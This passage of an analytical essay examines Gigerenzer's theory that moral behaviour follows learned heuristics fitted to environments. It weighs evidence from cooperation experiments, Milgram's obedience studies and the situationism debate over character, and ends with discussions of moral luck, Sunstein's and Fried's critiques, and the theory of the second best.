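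The evidence for the model comes from choices with no moral content. In one experiment that Rieskamp reanalyzed, participants guessed which share would do better. A correct guess earned 7 pence, and each of six clues cost 1 penny. Someone who bought all six could make at most 1 penny, while blind guessing earned 3.5 pence on average. Even so, a strategy of weighing all the clues best matched participants' early choices. They came to rely on the single best clue only with experience, which is hard to explain if they had calculated the costs and benefits at the start.

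Another experiment, by the psychologists Bröder and Schiffer (2006), tested whether people switch rules when their environment changes. Participants made 160 choices between shares. In one environment it was best to rely on the most important clue, and in the other it was best to weigh several. In the last 80 choices, 70 percent of people who had been in the second environment from the start appeared to weigh several clues, compared with only 27 percent of those who had moved there halfway through, even though the experimenters had given a hint to half of the people who faced a change. The difference was much smaller in the first environment, where 77 percent of those who had been there from the start and 65 percent of those who had moved there appeared to use the better rule.

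The model predicted a slower adjustment than Rieskamp observed in the group that lagged most. Changing the model so that old rewards fade from memory brought its average curve closer to the data. But the change improved the prediction of individual choices so little that, after a penalty for the extra complexity, the original model did better for 90 of the 120 participants.

One shortcoming is that the model gives each rule a single score for a whole environment. Someone who obeys her boss at work and splits bills equally with friends needs each rule to have different scores in different situations. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues propose a rival theory of how people choose strategies and report an experiment whose results fit it but not the earlier theories. If people learn which features of a problem favor which strategy, Fiske's relationships could be among those features. That would connect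 what triggers a rule to how people learn to use it, though nobody seems to have tested this for moral rules.

### Habits of cooperation

If people learn social rules this way, a habit formed where cooperation is rewarded should persist for a while where it isn't. Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) tested this in *Habits of Virtue* with 96 people, who first played about 50 rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, defecting against a cooperator earned 5 points instead of 4, and the probability of another round was 7/8. In the other, it earned 6 points, and the probability was 1/8. By the formulas for tit-for-tat, cooperation requires the probability of another round to be at least 1/4 in the first version and 1/2 in the second. As expected, most players came to cooperate in the first version and to defect in the second.

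Everyone then played several one-off games with anonymous partners. In the dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. People who had played the cooperative version gave away 22.7 percent of the money, compared with 9.5 percent for the others. Higher earnings can't explain this, because the experimenters had given the others more money at the start to make up for what they would lose by defecting.

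Participants might still have been thanking or punishing people they had just played with. Peysakhovich and Rand therefore ran an online version with 237 Americans, in which the recipients had not played the first game. The gap was similar, at 27.4 percent versus 16.5 percent.

The experiments show that a short time under different rules can change how people treat a stranger afterwards. They don't show how long this lasts, since the dictator game came straight after the training. There was also no neutral group in the laboratory, so cooperation may have made one group more generous, or defection may have made the other less generous.

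Michael Stagnaro, Antonio Arechar and David Rand (2017) compared participants who had experienced a central authority that punished people with participants who had not. Those who had experienced it were more generous in a later dictator game. They were not significantly more willing to punish other people's selfishness, except indirectly, through their greater generosity. In *Habits of Virtue*, players from the cooperative version had been more willing to punish selfishness, so the evidence that generosity carries over is stronger than the evidence that willingness to punish does.

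It's also unclear which rule the players took with them. Tit-for-tat doesn't specify how much to give a recipient who makes no moves, so they must have carried over something broader, perhaps "be generous to people here". Peysakhovich and Rand describe it as an internalized norm of appropriate behavior. The result is good evidence that people learn social habits from their environments, but weaker evidence that these habits are the heuristics on Gigerenzer's list.

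### Does haste reveal the habit?

Rand and his colleagues presented a more specific theory, the social heuristics hypothesis, in *Social heuristics shape intuitive cooperation* (2014). Under this hypothesis, people develop cooperation as an intuitive response because it usually benefits them in everyday life. If they stop to think, they may realize that they will never meet this partner again and would gain more by being selfish. Deliberation should therefore reduce cooperation in one-off encounters, but only among people whose daily lives have rewarded cooperation. Where people rarely benefit from cooperating, both intuition and deliberation should favor defection.

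*Habits of Virtue* provides some support. Participants answered three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a patch of mold doubles in size every day and covers a loaf in 12 days, and participants had to say when it covered half the loaf. The tempting answer is day 6, but the correct answer is day 11. The training clearly affected the 65 people who got at least one puzzle wrong, but had no clear effect on the 31 who got them all right. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, but 31 people are too few to establish that the training has no effect on careful thinkers.

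Most of the debate has been about time pressure. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) reported that people in a four-person game contributed more to a common project when they had to decide quickly. Rand later pooled the available experiments and found that, in settings where cooperating did not pay, people cooperated 17.3 percent more when the conditions encouraged intuition. Then 21 teams repeated the time-pressure experiment with plans registered in advance, and Bouwmeester and colleagues combined the results in a *Registered Replication Report* (2017).

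Among participants who kept to the time limits, hurried people contributed 10.37 percentage points more than those who had to wait, compared with 15.31 points in the original result. This may not be even a partial success, because leaving out people who miss the deadline can create a difference by itself. Suppose half of all people decide fast and always contribute 70 percent, while the other half decide slowly and always contribute 50 percent. Everyone can obey an instruction to wait, so that group averages 60 percent. Only the fast half meet the deadline, so the hurried group averages 70 percent, 10 points more, even though the deadline changed nobody's behavior.

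The replication team also analyzed all participants by assigned condition, whether or not they met the time limit. They concluded that the two analyses together fit this kind of selection bias and no causal effect of time pressure. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018), in *Is intuition really cooperative?*, reported support for the hypothesis from tests designed to improve on the earlier ones. The effect of haste remains doubtful, at least in the original experiment. The carry-over in *Habits of Virtue* does not depend on that effect, because people can learn a habit of generosity without following it more closely when in a hurry.

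### Bail decisions and invisible mistakes

Players in a laboratory game see their payoff after every round, but people in institutions often see only some of their mistakes. Gigerenzer cites a study by the psychologist Mandeep Dhami (2003) in which British magistrates' bail decisions appeared to follow a "fast-and-frugal tree", a short series of questions in a fixed order, any of which can settle the matter. The questions were mainly about what others had already asked for or decided. The magistrates tended to be strict if the prosecution opposed bail, or if the police or an earlier court had been strict.

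Suppose a magistrate sees 100 defendants who look alike, 10 of whom would flee or commit a crime if released. If she releases them all, she makes 10 mistakes, and people will hear about them. Detaining them all would be a mistake in 90 cases, but nobody can identify which ones, because nobody finds out what a detained person would have done. In the learning model, she sometimes loses points for releasing people but never for detaining them. She will therefore learn to detain too many people, even if she is conscientious and wants to be fair. Following the prosecutor also lets her share the blame.

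This is a plausible account of how an institution could shape a rule, but the tree's fit to the decisions doesn't prove it. Prosecutors and magistrates may agree because both react to the same facts, such as a serious charge. A better test would give some courts regular reports on detained defendants who were later acquitted, and check whether their magistrates began to rely less on the prosecution. An acquittal doesn't show that someone would have behaved well on bail, but it would give magistrates some information about the people they detain.

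### How many rules can a toolbox hold?

One objection to the adaptive toolbox is that researchers can always add another tool. Nobody can observe a rule directly, as Rieskamp stresses, so researchers have to infer it from what people look at and choose. Their answer depends on which rules they consider. Bröder and Schiffer included three more rules for weighing clues in their own analysis, and they classified more participants as weighing clues. They found no switch to the single best clue, whereas Rieskamp did after dropping the extra rules.

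Suppose a person makes five yes-or-no decisions, which can turn out in 32 ways. A theory with a single rule predicts one of these patterns, and if that pattern occurs, it is 32 times as probable under the theory as under coin tossing. Now suppose the theory is a toolbox of 16 rules, each predicting a different pattern, and the person is equally likely to use any of them. Someone tossing coins would match one of the rules half the time. The theory gives each of the 16 patterns a probability of only 1/16, so a pattern that matches a rule is just twice as probable under the theory as under coin tossing.

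Benjamin Scheibehenne, Jörg Rieskamp and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers (2013) reply to the objection with Bayesian methods that take a toolbox's size into account. A large toolbox can fit more behavior, but its predictions cover more possible outcomes, so each correct prediction counts less in its favor. With these methods, researchers can compare toolboxes of different sizes with one another and with theories that have no toolbox.

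This makes the objection manageable, provided that researchers list the rules and say how likely each one is before they see the data. Gigerenzer's moral toolbox does not yet meet that condition, because its list is unfinished and has no probabilities. To make it testable in Maria's case, researchers would have to predict, for example, that employees in her position copy their colleagues 60 percent of the time and follow the compliance officer 30 percent of the time, and explain why these figures should change in a different office.

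### How hard is it to find a good toolbox?

Another objection concerns where a well-fitted set of rules could come from. Each heuristic is easy to use, but Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues argue in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2019) that finding a good collection is extraordinarily hard. They build on work by Maria Otworowska and colleagues (2018).

One model represents an environment as a set of situations. In each situation, certain events are present or absent, and certain actions are good enough. A toolbox consists of several fast-and-frugal trees and another tree that selects which one to use. The problem is to find a toolbox that picks a good enough action in a large enough share of the situations.

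The number of candidate trees grows very quickly with the number of questions. There are about 3.6 million ways to order 10 questions and about 2.4 quintillion ways to order 20. A clever method may be able to skip nearly all the candidates, so their number alone doesn't show that the search is infeasible. However, Rich and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard. If a widely held assumption in computer science is correct, this means no method can solve every case without the work growing faster than any fixed power of the case's size.

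The difficulty remains whether people's rules come from individual learning, natural selection, culture or a mixture of these. Rich and colleagues show that it also remains when the rules and the environment developed together.

This result weakens the argument that people must rely on heuristics because maximizing is too hard, since acquiring a good toolbox of heuristics may also be too hard. Rich and colleagues call the toolbox theory "crucially incomplete" rather than false, because it appeals to adaptation without explaining how adaptation could have succeeded.

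A defender can reasonably reply that the proof covers every environment of the kind described, while people live in only some of them, and these may have regularities that make good rules easier to find. The defender would then need to specify those regularities, and several obvious candidates fail. In particular, Rich and colleagues show that the conditions that allow simple rules to work well are not enough to make those rules easy to find.

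Rieskamp and Otto's model avoids the problem because the person starts with a few rules and only has the easy task of learning which one works best. But the model doesn't explain where the rules came from or show whether any of them is good enough. The proof is compatible with the claim that much moral behavior follows simple rules, because people could follow rules that fit their surroundings poorly. It does make it harder to assume that people's rules usually fit well.

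## If the environment matters this much, what is left for character?

People who have learned to cooperate, or to follow orders, take the habit with them into the next situation. That is close to what most people mean by character, so a theory of learned rules seems to leave room for it. But Gigerenzer also denies that moral behavior results from character alone, and some of the writers he cites go further. Someone who doubts character might be claiming any of these things:

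- Traits such as honesty and compassion do not exist.
- They exist, but they are a poor guide to what a person will do on one particular occasion.
- They affect conduct only together with an environment, so the same trait can lead to different acts in different places.

Gigerenzer says explicitly that character variables matter, and that they are expressed in interaction with specific environments. In one of his examples, a wife plays tit-for-tat with a husband who is always nasty to her, so she becomes nasty too. With a kind husband, she would have stayed kind. It would be inaccurate to call her a nasty person, but she does have a lasting tendency to treat people as they treat her.

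The philosopher Gilbert Harman came closest to denying that traits exist. Gopal Sreenivasan, in *Errors about errors* (2002), attributes that view to both Harman and John Doris. In *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009), Harman made the more cautious claim that people's attributions of traits tend to be inaccurate because they ignore the situation. Psychologists call this habit the fundamental attribution error. Clarke, in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, doubts that it pervades everyday judgments of other people. Even if it does, traits could still exist and observers could be misjudging them.

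Doris's position is narrower than Sreenivasan's description suggests. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), he rejects "robust" traits, which would show in almost any relevant situation, including under pressure. He accepts "local" traits, which are stable over time but confined to very similar situations, so one person can be reliably honest in one setting and reliably dishonest in another. According to a review of his 2002 book *Lack of Character* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks robust traits are rare but does not claim that nobody has them. His main complaint is therefore that traits predict single acts badly.

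Doris begins with an experiment in which a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. She got help from 14 of the 16 people who had just found a dime in the coin slot, and from one of the 25 who hadn't. Two other teams repeated the experiment in the 1970s and found no such effect, so it is weak support for a theory of character, and Milgram's obedience experiments are stronger support.

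### What Milgram's participants did

In the early 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale that they were helping with a study of memory. Each volunteer was the "teacher" of a "learner" who secretly worked for Milgram. Whenever the learner made a mistake, the teacher had to give him an electric shock, starting at 15 volts and rising in 15-volt steps to 450. The shocks weren't real, but the learner protested as if they were, and an experimenter told hesitant teachers to go on.

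In Milgram's Experiment 5, 65 percent of participants went all the way to 450 volts. Psychiatrists had predicted 0.1 percent, and Yale seniors 1.2 percent. When Milgram asked people how far they would go themselves, the average answer was about 150 volts, and nobody said more than 300.

Experiment 5 was one of 23 versions. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 in which obedience meant going on to 450 volts, and found that 43.6 percent of the 740 participants did so. Obedience depended on, among other things, how legitimate and consistent the experimenter seemed, how close the learner was and whether others pressed the participant to disobey. In Milgram's own figures, the rate was about 20 percent when the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone and 10 percent when two fellow teachers refused. It was over 90 percent when someone else pressed the switch,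 though some people still refused.

These are large effects, but they leave plenty of room for differences between people. Suppose equal numbers take part with the experimenter in the room, where 65 percent go to the end, and with the experimenter on the telephone, where 20 percent do. Overall, 42.5 percent go to the end. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so:

total variance = 0.425 × 0.575 = 0.244

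variance between the two conditions = ((0.65 − 0.20)/2)² = 0.051

Moving the experimenter therefore accounts for about 21 percent of the variance. The other 79 percent is variation among people who faced the same condition. Expressed as a correlation, the effect is √0.21, or about 0.46. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer did a similar calculation for several classic experiments and found correlations of around 0.4. Critics of personality psychology had complained that traits rarely correlate with single acts above 0.3 or so. By the same measure, the most famous situations in psychology predict behavior somewhat better than traits do, which gives only modest support to Doris's thesis that behavior varies more with situations than with dispositions. But the remaining 79 percent includes mood, chance and what each participant believed about the shocks, as well as character.

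For ethical reasons, researchers can no longer run Milgram's full experiment. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Burger stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first demands to be let out, because 79 percent of Milgram's participants who passed that point went on to the end. Although Burger told people three times that they could leave and keep their $50, 70 percent were ready to continue, compared with 83 percent in Milgram's experiment. If 79 percent of Burger's 70 percent had also gone on to 450 volts, about 55 percent of his participants would have completed the experiment.

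In another version, a confederate sat beside the participant and refused to continue after 90 volts. Even so, 63 percent of participants carried on. The two groups had only 40 and 30 people, so the seven-point difference between them could easily be chance.

Later experiments in Poland also found high obedience. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* reports that in 2015 Dariusz Dolinski and his colleagues got a higher rate than Milgram had, though with weaker shocks. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, point out that Milgram's "teachers" taught nothing and only tested the learner. In their experiment, 36 of 40 people who only tested the learner went to 150 volts. They expected less obedience from people who had first taught the learner something, but the results only partly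 confirmed this.

### Obeying an authority or serving a cause?

Gigerenzer explains the results by the rule of following an authority's requests, and he thinks that signs of authority alone, such as a white coat, can trigger it. This rule conflicts with copying one's peers when they refuse to continue. Most participants still followed the authority in Burger's version, where one peer refused, but most copied their peers in Milgram's version with two refusing teachers. Perhaps this is because two refusers out of three look like a majority and one out of two doesn't.

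Milgram's theory was that people under an authority stop feeling responsible for what they do. Lawfare's *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm* objects that this can't explain why others refused in the same situation. Gigerenzer's rule has the same problem. If everybody has the rule and the experimenter triggers it, nobody should refuse. If only some people have it, or some have it more strongly than others, then participants already differed when they entered the laboratory, and that difference could be called character.

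In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who worked on *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher challenged the traditional account of Milgram's experiments. They think participants continued because they identified with the experiment's aims. Jarrett (2017), in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the “obedience experiments” were not really dangerous*, describes this "engaged followership" as a willingness to do bad things that seem good because they serve a grander cause, in this case science.

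The two accounts differ about what a bare order should do. Milgram's experimenter had four set phrases for hesitant teachers, beginning with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." Burger and two colleagues later reported that nobody in Burger's study continued after hearing the last phrase. That seems to count against an obedience rule, though only the most reluctant people heard that phrase. Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney (2014) avoided this problem by using one phrase per participant in a milder task. People continued longer when told that the experiment required it than when told they had no other choice.

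Participants' later comments also give Haslam and Reicher some support. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* reports an analysis in which many were proud to have taken part, though by then they knew they had hurt nobody. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes 91 conversations recorded straight after the sessions, in which most of the obedient participants said they had not believed the learner was being harmed. Participants who had gone up to 450 volts had an obvious motive to say this even if it was untrue. But if many of them were telling the truth, 65 percent is too high an estimate of how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger.

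Recent work by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy complicates both accounts. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, reports that they re-coded recordings of 136 sessions to check whether participants followed the whole procedure. According to PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026), none of the "obedient" participants did so from start to finish, and nearly half of their shock sequences contained at least one violation. Some read out the next question while the learner was screaming and couldn't have heard it. If they were simply doing what an authority asked, they should have followed the other instructions too, and if they were devoted to the science, they should have cared whether the learner could hear the question. Maybe many of them just wanted to finish as soon as possible.

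*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a recent critical review, accepts that the experiments show that situations influence behavior, but argues that researchers reported them selectively to support a bleak view of human nature. This seems fair. The changes in obedience between versions of the experiments are much better established than any single explanation of them.

### How stable are differences between people?

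Milgram tested each person only once, so a refusal could reflect a lasting disposition or just that person's state on the day. To look for lasting dispositions, Laurent Bègue and his colleagues (2015) contacted people months after they had taken part in a French version of the experiment staged as a television game show. The more conscientious and agreeable people had given stronger shocks. The study was small, but it illustrates Gigerenzer's point, because these traits are usually an advantage in a colleague or a neighbor.

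Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand (2014) provide better evidence of stability in *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*. They collected thousands of decisions from over 1,400 people. Those who were generous in one cooperation game tended to be generous in others, and the correlations were about as strong between decisions made an average of four months apart. But cooperative people were not especially likely to punish others for breaking norms, so the trait covers only part of what people call good character.

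A strong effect of environment is compatible with the effect of training in *Habits of Virtue*, because an environment can change how much everyone gives without changing who gives most. If Anna gives 40 percent in one place and Ben gives 20, and a harsher place halves both figures, Anna still gives twice as much as Ben. Whether someone notices the effect of environment or of character depends on whether they compare the two places or the two people.

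Traits also look stronger when researchers average behavior over many occasions. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested thousands of American schoolchildren for honesty in the 1920s. Children who cheated on one kind of test were only a little more likely to cheat on another, with a correlation of roughly 0.2. Suppose that r is the correlation between any two occasions. If we average each child's behavior over n occasions, and then over n others, the two averages correlate at

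nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between single occasions is r = 0.2, the reliability of a child's average is 0.71 over 10 occasions and 0.93 over 50. Someone who watched a child for a school year could therefore know a lot about how honest the child generally was and still predict poorly how the child would behave on a particular test.

Doris accepts that such averages reveal broad trends, but he points out that Seymour Epstein, a psychologist who championed averaging, called it "usually hopeless" to predict particular acts in particular situations. Doris adds that regular good behavior shows virtue only if some of the occasions put real pressure on the person to behave badly. An employer choosing a cashier may be satisfied with a good average over a year of small temptations, but that average would be a much weaker guide to what the cashier would do in Milgram's laboratory or in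 Battalion 101.

### What virtue ethicists reply

Rachana Kamtekar objects in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character* (2004) that the experiments test for separate dispositions to behave in stereotyped ways, such as a "helpfulness" that makes people pick up papers, in isolation from how people reason. In traditional virtue ethics, character includes how someone weighs competing demands. A teacher in Milgram's laboratory had made a promise to the experimenter and could hear the learner asking to be let out. We can't judge his character from the number of switches he pressed unless we also know how he weighed his promise against the learner's request.

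Sreenivasan also points out that participants may see a situation differently from the experimenter. If a child thinks that copying an answer is helping a friend, the experimenter may record a lapse in honesty that the child doesn't see as one. Jonathan Webber, in *Virtue, character and situation*, holds that the evidence favors local traits only if we think of traits as links between a stimulus and a response. If traits are inner inclinations, a person can have the same inclination every time but sometimes act on a stronger one.

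Doris answers those who locate virtue in perception rather than behavior by citing John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973), who sent seminary students to give a talk and placed a slumped, coughing man on their route. Students in a hurry were much less likely to stop. Some of them apparently failed to notice that the man needed help, so haste may have affected their moral perception as well as their actions. Other defenders of virtue ethics argue that virtue is rare and that most people were never expected to pass these tests. Doris grants that this is consistent with the data, but thinks it makes virtue ethics less attractive as a guide to what ordinary people can become.

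Christian Miller offers a middle position. He agrees that few people have the virtues, but he thinks most people have stable "mixed traits" that are neither virtues nor vices. For example, someone may reliably help when she feels guilty or cheerful, and reliably hold back when helping might embarrass her. An observer who doesn't know these conditions will think her inconsistent.

A mixed trait looks a lot like a heuristic together with its triggers, but Gigerenzer's rules are supposed to be widely shared, while Miller's traits can vary from person to person. If people respond to the same trigger in much the same way, shared rules explain most of their conduct. If the triggers differ between people and stay the same within each person for years, Miller's account is better. The evidence on stable cooperation favors lasting differences between people, but it doesn't identify their triggers.

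### Is choosing the right rule a virtue?

Gigerenzer's idea that acting responsibly largely means choosing the right heuristic resembles Aristotle's view that good character requires practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. A person who knows when to follow her colleagues and when to stop seems to have some of this wisdom.

But skill in choosing rules isn't enough for good character, because a swindler needs it too. He returns favors while he is gaining his victims' trust, copies the manners of their friends, and breaks both rules when that benefits him most. He lacks a decent goal, and Gigerenzer's theory deliberately doesn't supply one. So this skill is at most one part of good character, and the other part is caring about the right things.

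We also don't know whether the skill is general. Doris mentions research by the psychologist Stephen Ceci on how poorly mental abilities transfer between settings. People who are good at mathematics in a classroom, for instance, may not be much better than others at similar calculations at work. The share-picking experiments, in which many people kept using a rule after the environment had changed, are also discouraging. Somebody could judge very well when to defy a majority in a hospital and very badly in her own family. To find out, researchers would have to put the same people in several changing environments and check whether those who switch rules well in one also do so in the others. If they do, the theory has a place for something like Aristotle's practical wisdom, and otherwise the skill is another of the local traits Doris describes.

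People who know their limits can also choose which situations to enter. Doris imagines that a colleague with whom you have long been flirting invites you to dinner while your spouse is away. You would go if you trusted your character, but if you have learned from Milgram how strongly situations affect behavior, you decline by telephone, while it is still easy. Doris thinks that even someone who wants to imitate a perfectly virtuous person should sometimes follow that person's advice rather than their example, because the virtuous person could safely go to the dinner.

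### Luck and blame

If conduct depends so much on circumstances, people often deserve less credit or blame than they get. The philosopher Thomas Nagel calls it moral luck when a significant part of what someone does depends on factors beyond his control, and we still judge him for it. One of his examples is a man who became a concentration camp officer but might have led a harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man emigrated to Argentina on business in 1930 and lived quietly there, though he might have become an officer if he had stayed. We condemn only the officer, even though neither man controlled the difference between them.

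Gigerenzer accepts that moral luck is real and doesn't try to remove it. He rejects the assumption that people can control what is inside them but not what is outside, and points out that they create environments for their children and students. The philosopher Mark Alfano describes one way to do this, arguing that calling people generous tends to make them more generous, so virtue depends partly on what others say about us.

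This is good practical advice, but it doesn't solve Nagel's problem. Whether someone has the power, knowledge and inclination to improve her surroundings also depends on luck, and people in the worst environments usually have the least influence over them.

What an act reveals about a person is a separate question from whether the act was wrong. Suppose one person in a thousand is cruel and would always go to 450 volts in Milgram's experiment. If only one in a thousand had gone that far, as psychiatrists predicted, everyone who did could have been cruel. But 65 percent did, so learning that a man went to 450 volts raises the probability that he is cruel only from 0.1 to about 0.15 percent. He is probably quite ordinary, which is a reason not to call him a monster, but it was still wrong to go on shocking someone who was begging to be let out.

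How much blame a person deserves depends on what he could have noticed and done. A Dane who wants to be an organ donor but never registers has followed a rule that keeps him from becoming one, and he sees nothing in daily life that would alert him to this. Milgram's participants could tell from the learner's screams that something was wrong, and they could have stopped. Those who really thought the shocks were fake are less to blame, though they seriously risked someone else's safety. Anyone who shocks a stranger in a similar experiment after reading about Milgram has less excuse.

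Doris suggests that we should often blame people for "culpable naivete", which means entering a situation without considering how it might affect them. This would put some of the blame on earlier decisions, when it was easier to choose well. But we can't expect too much foresight, since he admits that many of the features that affect people are too subtle to spot. Whoever designed the situation usually understands it better. A hospital manager who punishes nurses for reporting mistakes can foresee that new nurses will learn to keep quiet, and she bears part of the blame when they do.

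## By what standard does a rule fit its environment well?

Nurses who have learned to keep quiet about mistakes may get on very well with one another, but whether their rule fits the hospital depends on what one wants the rule to achieve.

In much of the research behind the theory, nobody disputes the standard. Gigerenzer cites a study of managers at airlines and clothing companies who had to judge which past customers were still active. They classed anyone who had bought nothing for nine months as inactive. This simple rule was more accurate than a complex statistical model, and anyone can check such a rule by waiting to see who buys again.

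Accuracy is the measure of a good forecasting rule, but someone has to choose the measure for a moral rule, because Gigerenzer leaves moral goals to others.

Suppose a hospital has its nurses report every mistake they see for one year and keep quiet about mistakes for another. In the reporting year, eight fewer patients are injured, but four more nurses resign because of the bad feeling. Researchers could measure both differences, but they couldn't determine from them which rule is better. That depends on how bad a resignation is compared with an injury, and keeping quiet is better if one resignation is worse than two injuries. Hardly anyone would think a resignation is that bad, but they would be relying on a view about how much patients matter rather than a finding about heuristics.

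### Holding a group together

Group coherence is a possible standard, since Gigerenzer follows Darwin in treating it as an original function of morality, but he doesn't claim that whatever holds a group together is good. Reserve Police Battalion 101, for example, held together very well. Gigerenzer points out that terrorists, the Mafia and crack-dealing gangs also follow moral principles. A filmmaker who interviewed would-be suicide bombers whose bombs had failed to explode reported that all of them defended the attack on moral grounds.

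Darwin thought that a tribe with many loyal, obedient and brave members would defeat most other tribes. That counts as success by the standard of natural selection, though the defeated tribes would presumably have judged it differently. How a habit helped our ancestors also doesn't determine what we should use it for now, and Gigerenzer allows that morality may have other functions in modern societies.

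Gigerenzer also warns against reading modern values into other cultures. He uses the story in the Book of Genesis in which Lot offers his daughters to a violent mob to protect two guests, to show how serious a duty hospitality once was. That duty helps explain what Lot did, but anyone judging whether he was right still needs a standard of their own. Lot's culture prized hospitality, but that only establishes what its standard was, and his daughters might have preferred a different one.

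### Errors that need little moral theory

Sunstein thinks moral heuristics usually work but go wrong when people apply them outside the circumstances that made them sensible. One of his examples, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is "Do not distort the truth." Because Sunstein recommends avoiding contentious claims about what morality requires, he looks for errors that people with different moral theories could all recognise.

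The least demanding standard is consistency. In a problem by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most participants prefer a program that will save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. When the researchers describe the same programs in terms of deaths (400 people will die, or there is a two-thirds chance that all 600 will), most participants choose the gamble. It is hard to think of a moral theory that would make the right program depend on this wording. But participants may take the wording as a hint about which program the speaker favors, much as some people take a default as a recommendation. If so, they are responding to different information and may not be inconsistent.

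Another standard is the person's own goal. Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) asked people to choose between two cars. In a serious crash, drivers of the first had a 2 percent chance of dying. Drivers of the second had a 1 percent chance, plus a 0.01 percent chance that the airbag would kill them. Out of 10,000 drivers in serious crashes, 200 would die in the first car and 101 in the second. Over two-thirds of participants chose the first car. To defend that choice, they would have to think that one airbag death is worse than 100 other deaths.

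Koehler and Gershoff reply that when a safety device kills someone, people lose trust in manufacturers and regulators, which does further harm. Sunstein answers that this harm arises only because people hate such betrayals, so it can't justify hating them. His answer seems hasty, since a loss of trust can do damage whatever its cause. Still, someone who wants a car that will keep them alive would find a ratio of 100 to one hard to defend.

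Sunstein's more political examples rely on what he calls weak consequentialism, the view that consequences matter, possibly alongside rights and duties. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked people to set penalties for companies whose vaccines or birth control pills had harmed someone. Most chose the same penalty whether it would lead the company to make a safer product or to withdraw the product and leave less safe ones on the market. Sunstein considers this a mistake. But the legal scholar Matthew Adler pointed out that someone could agree that consequences matter and still think that what the company deserves always matters more. To call the choice a mistake, Sunstein has to assume the more controversial view that consequences sometimes outweigh desert.

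We can identify some errors without a complete moral theory, but Sunstein needs stronger assumptions for his examples about punishment than for those about wording and car safety.

### A shortcut or a principle?

When people guess a number, the correct number is clearly the goal and the rule of thumb is only a means. In *Moral heuristics and the means/end distinction*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried asks how we can tell means from ends in morality. The rule "Never knowingly sell a product that will kill someone" could be a shortcut to saving lives or a principle that people hold for its own sake.

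Fried gives the example of a child who falls down a well. The public spends millions on the rescue, and the rescuers risk their lives. If someone asked the same public for a tenth of the money for safety measures that would save 100 lives, Fried expects that almost everyone would refuse. The rescue costs 1,000 times as much per life saved as the safety measures would. But people may also think it wrong to stand by while a child they can see is dying, in which case the rescue isn't a failed attempt to save as many lives as possible.

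Fried suggests that an intuition should count as a principle only if a person examines it hard, alongside their other principles, and still holds it as an end in itself. The parents who divide their attention equally every day might learn that the middle child has missed out. If they then change the rule, it was a shortcut to equal childhoods. If they keep it, treating the children alike each day was at least part of what they wanted. Fried concedes that this test may be too weak. A stubborn person can turn any habit into a principle by refusing to give it up, and someone who has always gone along with colleagues may sincerely call it loyalty when challenged.

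Gigerenzer avoids the term "moral heuristics" because he thinks the same rules guide moral and nonmoral choices. This spares him part of Fried's problem, since hardly anyone would defend leaving a default alone as a moral principle, and so nobody will confuse that rule with the goal. The problem remains for the equality heuristic and for returning favors, which many people regard as duties. Using rules with no moral content also has a drawback. For example, "do what your peers do" contains no clue about when it has gone wrong, while someone who follows "don't lie" at least knows that honesty is at stake.

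The philosopher Regina Rini, in a 2016 article excerpted in the lecture notes *Quick Objections*, argues that psychologists who try to settle the matter by finding out which intuitions come from unreliable mental processes must make moral judgments themselves. To call a process unreliable, they must already have some idea of which answers are right, and a critic can then ask which psychological process produced that idea.

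### The theory of the second best

One popular standard is the calculated optimum. Many philosophers accept that nobody can work out the best action in real life but think that people should get as close to this ideal as they can. Gigerenzer objects with a result from economics, the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. Suppose the best outcome requires meeting several conditions at once. If one can't be met, meeting the others is generally no longer best, and meeting more of them may improve the outcome, worsen it or leave it unchanged.

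For example, suppose a factory makes a product that costs 4 euros per unit, and each unit does 8 euros' worth of damage to a river. Buyers will take q units at a price of 20 − q euros. The total gain is what the units are worth to the buyers, minus the costs and the damage:

total gain = (20q − q²/2) − 4q − 8q = 8q − q²/2

This is highest at q = 8. The factory is guaranteed to sell that quantity if it pays for the damage and competition drives the price down to what it pays per unit. Without competition, the factory is a monopoly and sells whatever quantity brings it the most profit.

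| Conditions met | Units sold | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 | 32 |
| Competition only | 16 | 0 |
| Paying for damage only | 4 | 24 |
| Both | 8 | 32 |

The monopoly sells less to keep its price up, and in this example that exactly offsets the incentive to produce too much when pollution is free. If the government can't charge for pollution, breaking up the monopoly eliminates the entire gain.

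Similarly, a person who reasons a little more like an ideal calculator can end up doing worse. Suppose that breaking a promise would do 3 units of good that are easy to foresee and 5 units of harm, through lost trust, that are hard to foresee. Someone who could foresee everything would keep the promise, and so would someone who always keeps promises without considering consequences. Someone who weighs only the foreseeable consequences would break it and do 2 units of net harm.

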